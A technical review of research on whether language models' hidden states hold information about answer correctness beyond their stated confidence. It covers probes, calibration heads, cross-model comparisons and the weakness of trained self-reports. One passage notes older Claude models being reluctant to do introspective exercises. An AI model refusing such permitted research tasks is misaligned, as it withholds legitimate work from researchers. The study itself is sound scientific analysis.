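A head trained on outcomes usually has a lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. Three arrangements inside the model could produce this result.

Under the two-signals hypothesis, the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, and the stated number comes from something else, such as how readily the model commits to an answer. Under the bad-readout hypothesis, there is only one signal, and the model distorts it when turning it into a number, for example by pushing everything towards 90%. Under the no-extra-signal hypothesis, the hidden states contain no more information about correctness than the output's wording, stated number and token probabilities together. The head is then better calibrated than the stated number only because its training used graded answers.

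| Hypothesis | AUROC of the head | Effect of rescaling the output's scores | Effect of changing the accuracy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | Higher than that of any score in the output | Head still ranks answers better | Stated confidence stays the same |
| Bad readout | About the same as that of stated confidence | Gap in ECE closes | Stated confidence changes too |
| No extra signal | No higher than that of the best score in the output | Gap in ECE closes | No separate signal to change |

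ECE can't distinguish between the three, because a head trained on outcomes should have a low ECE under all of them. AUROC is more useful, but a readout that adds noise as well as inflating the number also lowers the AUROC of stated confidence, which makes one signal look like two. Much also depends on whether the output includes token probabilities. An operator with access to them may have far more information than a user who sees only the number stated in the text.

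### The angle between two probes

Miao and Ungar make the most direct case that accuracy and stated confidence are separate signals. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem but not to solve it, and a joint prompt asked for a rating and then a solution. They took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt.

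In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the success-rate probe read the solution-only prompt, and its scores correlated with the success rate at $r=0.80$. The stated-confidence probe read the rating-only prompt. Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the two probes, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for confidence, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a,w_c)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

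This measure is 1 when the weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents accuracy and stated confidence in separate subspaces.

They also computed the two directions more simply, by subtracting the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases. They did the same for accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this drop the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem get mistaken for confidence.

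A cosine near zero between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions is weak evidence that the two are separate. Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions. If we drew a random pair for each of the model's 28 layers, at least one cosine would exceed 0.04 in absolute value more than a third of the time. A better baseline would be the cosine between two accuracy probes fitted on different halves of the questions. With thousands of weights and limited data, even that cosine could be well below 1.

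The different prompts add another difficulty, because the model's hidden state at the last token depends on whether it was asked to solve a problem or to rate it. The same information could therefore lie along a different direction after each request.

Even on the same hidden states, weights at right angles can produce scores that rise and fall together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the two probes' scores is

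$$\frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c)}}$$

The correlation between two probes' scores equals the cosine between their weights only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state have equal variance and correlate at 0.9, and each probe reads one of them. The weights then have a cosine of 0, but the scores correlate at 0.9.

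Miao and Ungar answer part of this objection in an appendix. They reduced matched hidden states to 200 dimensions and found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. Removing a probe's own ten directions reduced its $R^2$ to about zero. The highest correlation between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions was 0.40 in one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 in most others.

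These removal tests are much better evidence than the cosine, because they measure what the directions predict. In this model, most of the information about accuracy lies outside the directions that predict stated confidence, which counts against the hypothesis of a single signal on an inflated scale. But the tests don't rule out the no-extra-signal hypothesis. Miao and Ungar compare their method with token probabilities on calibration error and similar measures but not on AUROC, so the token probabilities might rank the answers just as well. The weak overlap also follows partly from the model's behaviour. If stated confidence barely follows the success rate, two accurate probes must give weakly correlated scores, however the model arranges the information.

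The −0.63 is harder to interpret. The hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. Two separate signals should give a cosine near zero, so a strongly negative value would better fit a linked signal with the wrong sign. But chance can also produce large values here, because differences between averages tend to follow the few directions in which hidden states vary most. If the states varied equally in ten directions and hardly at all in the rest, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.32. Accuracy also fell when Miao and Ungar artificially shifted the stated confidence under the joint prompt, which hints that the two are linked, but pushing hard on hidden states can damage performance for unrelated reasons.

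### Two kinds of confidence before the answer

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues also found two signals, but both were forms of confidence. At the last token before the answer, linear probes on Gemma 3 27B explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the rescaled token probability of the chosen option. The two signals overlapped little. The hidden state explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than the token probability could, and 45 points more of the variance in token probability than stated confidence could.

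The 58% is unsurprising because the final hidden state at that token determines the answer's probabilities. The 39% is more informative because it means part of the later rating was predictable before the model answered.

Neither the correctness probe nor the token probability was a good guide to accuracy. The probe's AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the token probability's 0.62, as the no-extra-signal hypothesis predicts. But the questions were obscure, so the model may have had little information about the answers for any probe to find. A thousand questions is also a small training set for a probe with 5,376 weights.

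### Good information on a bad scale

In the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the stated probabilities were informative but miscalibrated. Over 3,020 forecasts, a probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But the probe was no better at ranking forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Its advantage on this test was entirely in calibration, and an isotonic map fitted to the stated probabilities could probably have provided much the same improvement.

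Equal AUROCs don't prove that two scores contain the same information, because the scores may be wrong on different forecasts. A regression that uses both scores would test this. Sarfati and colleagues provide indirect evidence from prompts in which they removed a news article or added a misleading one. Over 1,792 such changes, a similar probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time, and the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57. This is only modest evidence that the two share a source, since separate signals would also tend to move together if both depended on the articles.

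The probes also ranked better than the stated probabilities in two general-purpose models that nobody had trained for these forecasts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROC was 0.768 for the probe and 0.669 for the stated probability. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.783 and 0.691. Some responses had already mentioned an answer or a probability in the reasoning that the probe read. Without those responses, the probe's lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

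So GLM-4.5-Air's hidden states contained information that its stated probability lacked. The forecasting model's extra training may have brought more of that information into its statements. Results from competition mathematics suggest a similar effect. A probe on the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894, while the best alternative, token probabilities averaged over the response, had 0.752. After training that rewarded well-calibrated statements, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865, so the gap shrank by more than half.

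### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues traced a model's judgment from its hidden states to its answer on the logic task, in which the model decides whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 candidates. Half were valid, so its accuracy was 50%.

The model's output probabilities did distinguish valid candidates from invalid ones. Let $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ be the logits of the two answers. The model answers yes whenever the margin

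$$m=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$$

is above zero. The margin was above zero for every candidate, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, but it was higher for valid candidates and ranked them with an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no graded examples, although it relies on knowing that half the candidates are valid.

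A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964, so some information in the hidden states didn't reach the margin. This gap almost disappeared in larger models. The table shows accuracy when the model could answer only yes or no, and its differences were calculated before rounding.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
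| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

This experiment also gives a reason to distrust cosines, because a readout can have a low cosine and still lose almost no information. In the 4B model, the direction that the model uses to answer yes or no had a cosine of only about 0.26 with the difference between the average valid and average invalid hidden states, yet it separated valid from invalid candidates as well as the probe's direction did.

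The threshold depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the 0.6B model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, while the order of the margins stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79). The examples therefore had much the same effect as fitting the threshold.

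Changing the threshold is not enough to fix some failures. When the 4B model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of yes and no, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked the candidates almost perfectly backwards. On the task about an ant's position on a grid, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.54 on long paths and the probe had 0.58, both close to chance. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59. This gap is larger than in the logic task and fits the two-signals hypothesis better.

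Villuri and colleagues studied judgments about given candidates, in synthetic tasks with yes-or-no answers. A model needs more steps to state its confidence in its own answer as a number, and they did not test whether information is lost at the same point in that case.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text, identified food in photographs that Ferdous had blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In most conditions, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. With strong glare, for example, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence.

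Each condition had only 100 photographs, and the model got 99 of the undamaged ones right, so the AUROC for that condition depends on a single error. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22% but both scores stayed high. The token probability had an AUROC of 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5, the chance level. The model's internal features may have contained no information about correctness, or a probe might have found some that neither score contained.

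### Which hypothesis fits which result

The AUROCs are easiest to compare when each probe is listed next to the best output-based score that the researchers tested it against.

| Model and task | Probe | Output score | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, obscure facts | 0.59 | 0.62 (token probability) | No extra signal |
| Forecasting model, news events | 0.756 | 0.758 (stated probability) | Bad readout |
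| GLM-4.5-Air, news events | 0.783 | 0.691 (stated probability) | Two signals, or a noisy readout |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probability) | Two signals, or a noisy readout |
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 0.964 | 0.887 (margin) | Mostly bad readout |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 0.989 | 0.980 (margin) | Almost no extra signal |

The gap for Qwen3-8B differs greatly between the two tasks, so it can't be a fixed property of the model. The form of the output probably explains much of the difference. In the logic task, one token expresses the whole judgment, and its probability contains nearly all the information a linear probe can find. In mathematics, the token probabilities are spread over a long solution and mostly reflect how predictable its wording is. A head can therefore add the most when answers are long, or when the only alternative is the model's stated confidence.

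Miao and Ungar's removal tests are consistent with the model representing accuracy and stated confidence as separate signals. The tests don't show whether the gap between accuracy and confidence would close if confidence were measured by token probabilities instead.

### What interventions add

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and observe the output.

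Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence and measured how often it abstained. They averaged the model's hidden states over high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for low-confidence ones. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the difference should reflect confidence rather than correctness. They then added this difference to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model responded to new questions. From the strongest steering towards low confidence to the strongest towards high confidence, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

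Confidence can therefore change what the model does with little effect on its accuracy. However, this result follows partly from the definition of "high confidence" used here. It meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector already included some push away from abstention.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces where Gemma's stated confidence comes from. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break and then a place for its rating. Changing the hidden state at the line break affected the rating most at layers 21–25, while changing it at the colon just before the rating had the most effect at layers 30–35. Replacing the line-break state of a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Together with tests that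 blocked the flow of information between tokens, these results suggest that the model evaluates an answer as it finishes it and retrieves that evaluation when it writes the rating.

That stored evaluation also helps the model find mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but 68% of its wrong ones too. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring one layer's hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability.

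This is evidence against the most extreme version of the two-signals hypothesis, in which stated confidence reflects no information about accuracy. In Gemma, the state that drives the rating also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Probes alone can't settle the question, because in the same study they could still predict the model's verdict from hidden states at the tokens just after the line break, even though restoring those states had no effect on the verdict.

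The model's internal state still seems to hold some information about accuracy that its output doesn't express. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence reached 0.524, and a combination of the output's scores did no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.774, against 0.568 for the output's scores. Kumaran and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.007 between the probe for detecting errors and one for whether the model knows the answer, but that is well within the range for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. Better evidence that the two probes capture different information is that the line-break state still improved predictions after they included the second probe's score.

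These interventions either shift the hidden state along a direction defined by the model's own confidence or restore a whole hidden state, which contains many kinds of information. A more specific test would fit a direction to graded outcomes, remove whatever predicts stated confidence, and shift the hidden state along what remains. If stated confidence changed with the shift, the model would be using that information, but poorly. If stated confidence stayed the same while the model became better or worse at catching its errors, that would be strong evidence that accuracy and stated confidence have separate signals.

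## Whether a calibrated head shows self-knowledge

Even if accuracy has its own signal in the hidden states, that signal may have little to do with the particular model. Some questions defeat almost every model, and a head can do well just by recognising them. A successful head may be reading any of four things:

| What the head reads | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is hard for anyone | Few models can name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture |
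| This model lacks the fact | Most models answer Glasgow, but this one almost never does |
| This answer is wrong | The model usually answers Glasgow, but this time it answered York |
| Information that the model itself uses | The model declines to answer because its hidden state marks York as doubtful |

Difficulty is a property of the question, while a missing fact or a wrong answer concerns the model. But someone else could know about either of these without the model behaving any differently, so a model has self-knowledge in a strong sense only if it uses the information.

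No ECE or AUROC score can establish that a model has self-knowledge. If an examiner correctly predicts a student's mark on every question, her predictions have perfect calibration and discrimination. She may know which questions most students fail, which lessons this student missed, and how he looks when he is guessing. The student may still believe he got everything right. His self-knowledge would show in what he does, such as leaving a question blank or going back to an answer he doubts, but her predictions would be just as good whether or not he had it.

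A simple sum separates difficulty, missing facts and individual mistakes. Let $y$ be the grade of one answer (1 or 0), $p$ this model's success rate on the question, $d$ the average success rate of a pool of models on it, and $a$ the pool's average over all questions. Then

$$y-a=(d-a)+(p-d)+(y-p)$$

The first bracket is difficulty, the second is what this model knows or lacks compared with others, and the third is how this answer differs from the model's usual result. Over the whole pool the three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $y$. If difficulty varies most, a head can predict $y$ well from difficulty alone. The sum has no term for the model's own use of the information, because that use is not part of predicting $y$.

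### Predicting another model's mistakes

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), their head's estimate that a model knows the answer, reflects more than the question's difficulty. They took two models with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned to predict its own success on trivia questions. In the test set, A correctly answered 650 questions that B missed, and B correctly answered 826 that A missed.

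| Model that alone answered correctly | Mean score from A's head | Mean score from B's head |
|---|---|---|
| A (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer. If the heads measured only difficulty, they would have agreed on which set was harder, so P(IK) contains something specific to the model. The differences are small, at 0.055 and 0.068. They also don't show that the specific part comes from the model's internal state. The training labels recorded which topics each model was good at, so a predictor trained on the same labels without access to that state might have learned as much.

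To address this, Kadavath and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained each model on its own grades and, separately, on the other model's. Both models predicted A's grades with an AUROC of 0.863. On B's grades, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

Such comparisons need care, because one model may simply be a better predictor or an easier target. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a similar point: a model can predict its own outputs better than another model's just because the two differ in training. Testing both models on both sets of grades removes most of the problem. If $R_{s\to t}$ is the AUROC of a predictor built on model $s$ for the grades of model $t$, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

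$$\delta=\tfrac12\left[(R_{1\to1}-R_{2\to1})+(R_{2\to2}-R_{1\to2})\right]$$

A predictor that is better overall raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so its advantage cancels out. For Kadavath and colleagues' two models, $\delta$ is 0.013.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with newer models on MMLU in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They used whole language models as predictors, rather than small heads, and fine-tuned these models with LoRA to give the probability of "yes" when asked whether a named model answers a question correctly. Some predictors receive only the question, and others also receive the answer. The table gives $\delta$, calculated from the published AUROCs.

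| Pair of models | Predictor sees | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | −0.014 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. When predictions use only the question, a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness is positive for every pair but never above 0.013. Chance variation between training runs is about as large. For example, Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself has an AUROC of 0.719 in one of their tables and 0.730 in another. An advantage of about 0.01 may exist, but it would hardly matter in practice.

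When the answer is visible, models are slightly worse at predicting their own correctness than each other's. A likely reason is that the predictor can mark the answer, and a model that believes York is correct will mark it as correct, while another model may know it is wrong. The predictor's general ability also matters more than whether it is judging its own answers. In a comparison of five models without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and its lowest AUROC was for its own correctness.

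Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. In a version that was given the question and the chosen letter, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The general predictor had about eight times as much training data as each specialised one, which helps explain its lead. Still, training on other models' answers did not make Qwen3-8B worse at predicting its own correctness.

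These results are weaker evidence against privileged self-knowledge than they may seem. The prompt refers to a named model in the third person, and fine-tuning changes the predictor's weights, so the predictor's hidden states may differ from those the model has when it answers the question itself. Linear probes on frozen models avoid this problem.

### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they fitted a self-probe that predicts whether the model's answer will be right from its hidden states at the last token of the question. They also fitted outside probes, which predict whether the same answer will be right from another model's hidden states for the same question. One of the outside models was an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and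 does not write answers. The questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe led on the factual questions, but probes on Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictors of the other two models. Gemma therefore seems to represent questions more informatively in general.

However, the full test sets are a weak test of self-knowledge, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models agreed in correctness on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose two models answer every question once, without randomness, and half of all their answers are right. On the 80% of questions where they agree, $p-d$ is zero. On the rest, it is 0.5 for one model and −0.5 for the other. The variance of $p-d$ is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$,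 out of a total variance of 0.25. Only a fifth of the variance is therefore specific to a model, and an outside probe can predict the rest as well as a self-probe can.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these subsets, because the two models' grades there are exact opposites. If the outside model's hidden state perfectly revealed whether that model was right, an outside probe trained on the subset could reverse that signal and predict every grade of the target model without access to the target's internal state. The self-probe's advantage would then vanish even if the target had privileged information.

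But keeping the original probes creates the opposite bias. On the full set, that same perfect signal would match the target's grade 80% of the time, so the outside probe would learn to rely on it. On the disagreement subset, the signal would always be wrong. The self-probe's lead therefore combines its gain from the target's private signal with the outside probe's loss from following its own model's signal. Both effects require information specific to a model, so a lead is still evidence that such information exists, but its size does not measure how much of it the target has. A better estimate would come from measuring how much worse a probe that reads both models' hidden states performs without the target's.

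On the disagreement subsets, self-probes beat outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The lead in AUROC itself is small. When they added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as another outside source, the three original models' self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant.

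These figures imply that the self-probes' AUROCs on the disagreement subsets were only about 0.50 to 0.57 when averaged over layers. At the best layer, they were about 0.53 to 0.59. A model's hidden states thus contain some information about its own knowledge that its peers' hidden states lack, but hardly enough to predict which questions in those subsets it will get right.

Self-probes had no such advantage in mathematics. On MATH, they trailed the best outside probe by 0.004 to 0.011. On GSM1K, a set of school problems, outside probes mostly did better, although each pair of the original models disagreed on at most 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can represent, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has retained. The pattern across layers fits this explanation. On factual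 questions, the self-probes' lead was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network.

Much of the factual signal comes from the names in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. A model's hidden state may reflect both how obscure a name is in general and how well this model knows it, so the result doesn't settle whether the signal reflects the question's difficulty or gaps in the model's knowledge.

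### Controls for difficulty and prompt features

A peer model is a demanding comparison. A control that needs less compute is a classifier that sees only features of the question, such as its length and the words in it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the best of four such classifiers. Kazei wrote 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Models usually get the questions about later events wrong, and most of those questions mention a recent year, so a probe can look accurate by detecting the year. The obscure questions help to expose this, because models often get them wrong even though the answers aren't recent.

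For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden-state probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only classifier on all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on those about older events, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. The probes' accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, so these differences are weak evidence at best. Testing every layer and reporting the best one also gives the probe a slight advantage.

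Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two public trivia datasets, with margins of 21 to 25 points over the question-only classifiers. On PopQA, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that post-training might. Llama 3's developers had tested their model's factual knowledge and trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. If this explanation is right, training can put information about missing facts into hidden states. But question-only classifiers can't recognise how obscure a name is unless it appeared in their training data, whereas another language model can. Llama's large margin may therefore partly reflect general question difficulty, and a probe on another model's hidden states would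 show how much.

Kazei also argues that a model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse or try to answer, because the model itself determines this. They need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. The probe results are consistent with this argument. For telling refusals from wrong answers, the hidden state added 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, far more than it added for predicting correctness on the same questions.

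*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much a difficulty control can change a result. The study uses a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The study examines the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, keeping only cases in which the model has not yet stated an answer. In the first set of puzzles, hidden states predicted the eventual grade with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities alone.

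For a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, including the number of rules and the depth of the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). With only token probabilities in the baseline, adding the hidden states increased the score on the same puzzles by 0.153. Features of the puzzle thus predict much of what the hidden states seemed to add. This overlap could also occur if the hidden states reflected the model's own difficulty, since a model usually has more difficulty with harder puzzles.

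### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant, along with everything else that depends only on the question. Most published AUROCs barely reflect this comparison. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA test has 1,000 questions with ten answers each, so each question yields at most 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The whole set contains nearly 20 million right-wrong pairs, and more than 99.8% of them compare answers to different questions.

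Xi and colleagues found that when comparing answers to the same question, their head had an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. This within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC on every dataset, and no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Picking the answer with the highest head score was about as accurate as picking the most common one. So the head mostly detects which questions the model can answer, even though it read the hidden state after the reasoning, when information about the particular answer should have been available.

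The looped model did somewhat better on logic puzzles. In 73 pairs of answers from the second set, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time. A simple classifier of the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so an outside reader of the text could do just as well. In most pairs the wrong answer came earlier in the text. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting haste. On school mathematics, it ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, with an interval that included chance.

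A head that does distinguish answers to the same question may be detecting the model's own judgement of them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Four models answered each question eight times and then judged one right and one wrong answer of their own. Among the cases with a clear verdict, Lu examined those where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

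Suppose a right answer shifts the hidden state by a vector $u$ and a wrong one by $-u$, while an answer the model will endorse shifts it by $v$ and one it will reject by $-v$. A common way to find a "correctness" direction is to take the average hidden state for right, endorsed answers and subtract the average for wrong, rejected ones, which gives $2(u+v)$. The difference between endorsed errors and rejected right answers is $2(v-u)$. Along the correctness direction, endorsed errors therefore score higher by

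$$2(u+v)\cdot2(v-u)=4\left(\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2\right)$$

This is positive whenever the model's verdict moves the hidden state more than correctness does. Lu found that endorsed errors scored higher in most layers after the early ones. They also scored higher with a direction fitted to the grades alone, in all eight tests that fitted the direction on one subject and applied it to the other.

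Lu selected cases in which grade and verdict conflict, so the result does not show how often ordinary heads go wrong. The directions are also just differences between averages, and a fitted probe might better separate the influence of the grade from that of the verdict. But the result does show that training a head on correct grades does not guarantee that it detects correctness. A head that follows the model's verdict is in one way closer to the model's own view than a head that detects difficulty. When the verdict is wrong, though, the head is tracking a false belief, which is not self-knowledge.

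### Why trained self-reports are weak evidence

It may seem simpler to ask the model what it knows. The difficulty is that post-training has shaped how the model talks about itself. How much a report should change our minds depends on how much more likely it is when the inner state is present than when it is absent:

$$\frac{P(\text{state}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no state}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{state})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{no state})}\times\frac{P(\text{state})}{P(\text{no state})}$$

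Suppose developers have rewarded modest wording, and the model says "I may be wrong" on 60% of questions where its internal state registers a missing fact and on 50% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, so if both kinds of question are equally common, the sentence raises the probability that the model has registered a missing fact only from 50% to about 55%. Training the model to sound confident likewise makes "I'm sure" weak evidence about its internal state.

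*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) makes this argument about a harder case, whether AI systems have experiences or desires. It says that current models' self-reports are spurious for many reasons and proposes training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, while limiting incentives that bias the reports. Researchers could then check whether the reports are consistent across contexts and supported by evidence from the model's internals. One convenient question to ask a model about itself is whether its answer is right, because a grader can check the answer.

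A head fitted to a frozen model can provide such internal evidence because its training leaves both the hidden states and the model's wording unchanged. If the head's score agrees with the model's stated confidence, that is some evidence of self-knowledge. Once developers train the model to state the head's score, agreement shows only that the training worked. Agreement is also weak evidence if the head was trained on stated confidence, since the head then learns how the model was trained to talk. Even a head trained on graded answers isn't fully independent of post-training, which also changes the hidden states, as Llama's large margins suggest.

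Post-training affects what models report about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes older Claude models that were reluctant to do introspective exercises, while versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A poor score on such a test may reflect unwillingness to answer as much as a lack of access to internal states. Reports shaped by post-training can still be informative. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers plant a concept in a model's hidden states and ask whether it notices anything. The ability to notice seems to come largely from post-training. Even when the prompts gave models no incentive to make up a detection, they noticed a moderate share of the planted concepts and reported none that weren't there. With so few false alarms, the first ratio in the formula is high, and the report is good evidence.

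Researchers can also test a model's self-reports by comparing its predictions of its own behaviour with an outsider's. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary of *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained on their own behaviour predicted their hypothetical choices better than other models did. The advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to new tasks. According to Lu, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) shows that surface cues can reproduce performance that looks introspective. Question-only baselines reveal the same problem in calibration heads.

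### Whose knowledge is it?

Critics can reply that a head added from outside gives knowledge to the researcher, not the model. The researcher chooses the layer, has the answers graded and fits the weights. The grades determine which direction in the hidden states counts as correctness and how a position along it is converted to a probability.

The cross-model results support this reply. On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states often predicted Qwen's grades as well as probes on Qwen's own. A head that predicts Qwen's grades from Gemma's hidden states doesn't show that Gemma knows Qwen, so an equally good head on Qwen doesn't show that Qwen knows itself.

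A linear head gives some support to the idea of self-knowledge, because it computes one weighted sum, which any later layer of the model could compute too. The information is therefore in a form the model could easily use, unlike a pattern that takes a large separate network to extract. A developer can also build the head into a system, for example by letting an agent run a tool call only when the score is high enough. The combined system then acts on an estimate of its own reliability. But a head that reads a different model could do the same job, so this doesn't show that the original model has access to the information.

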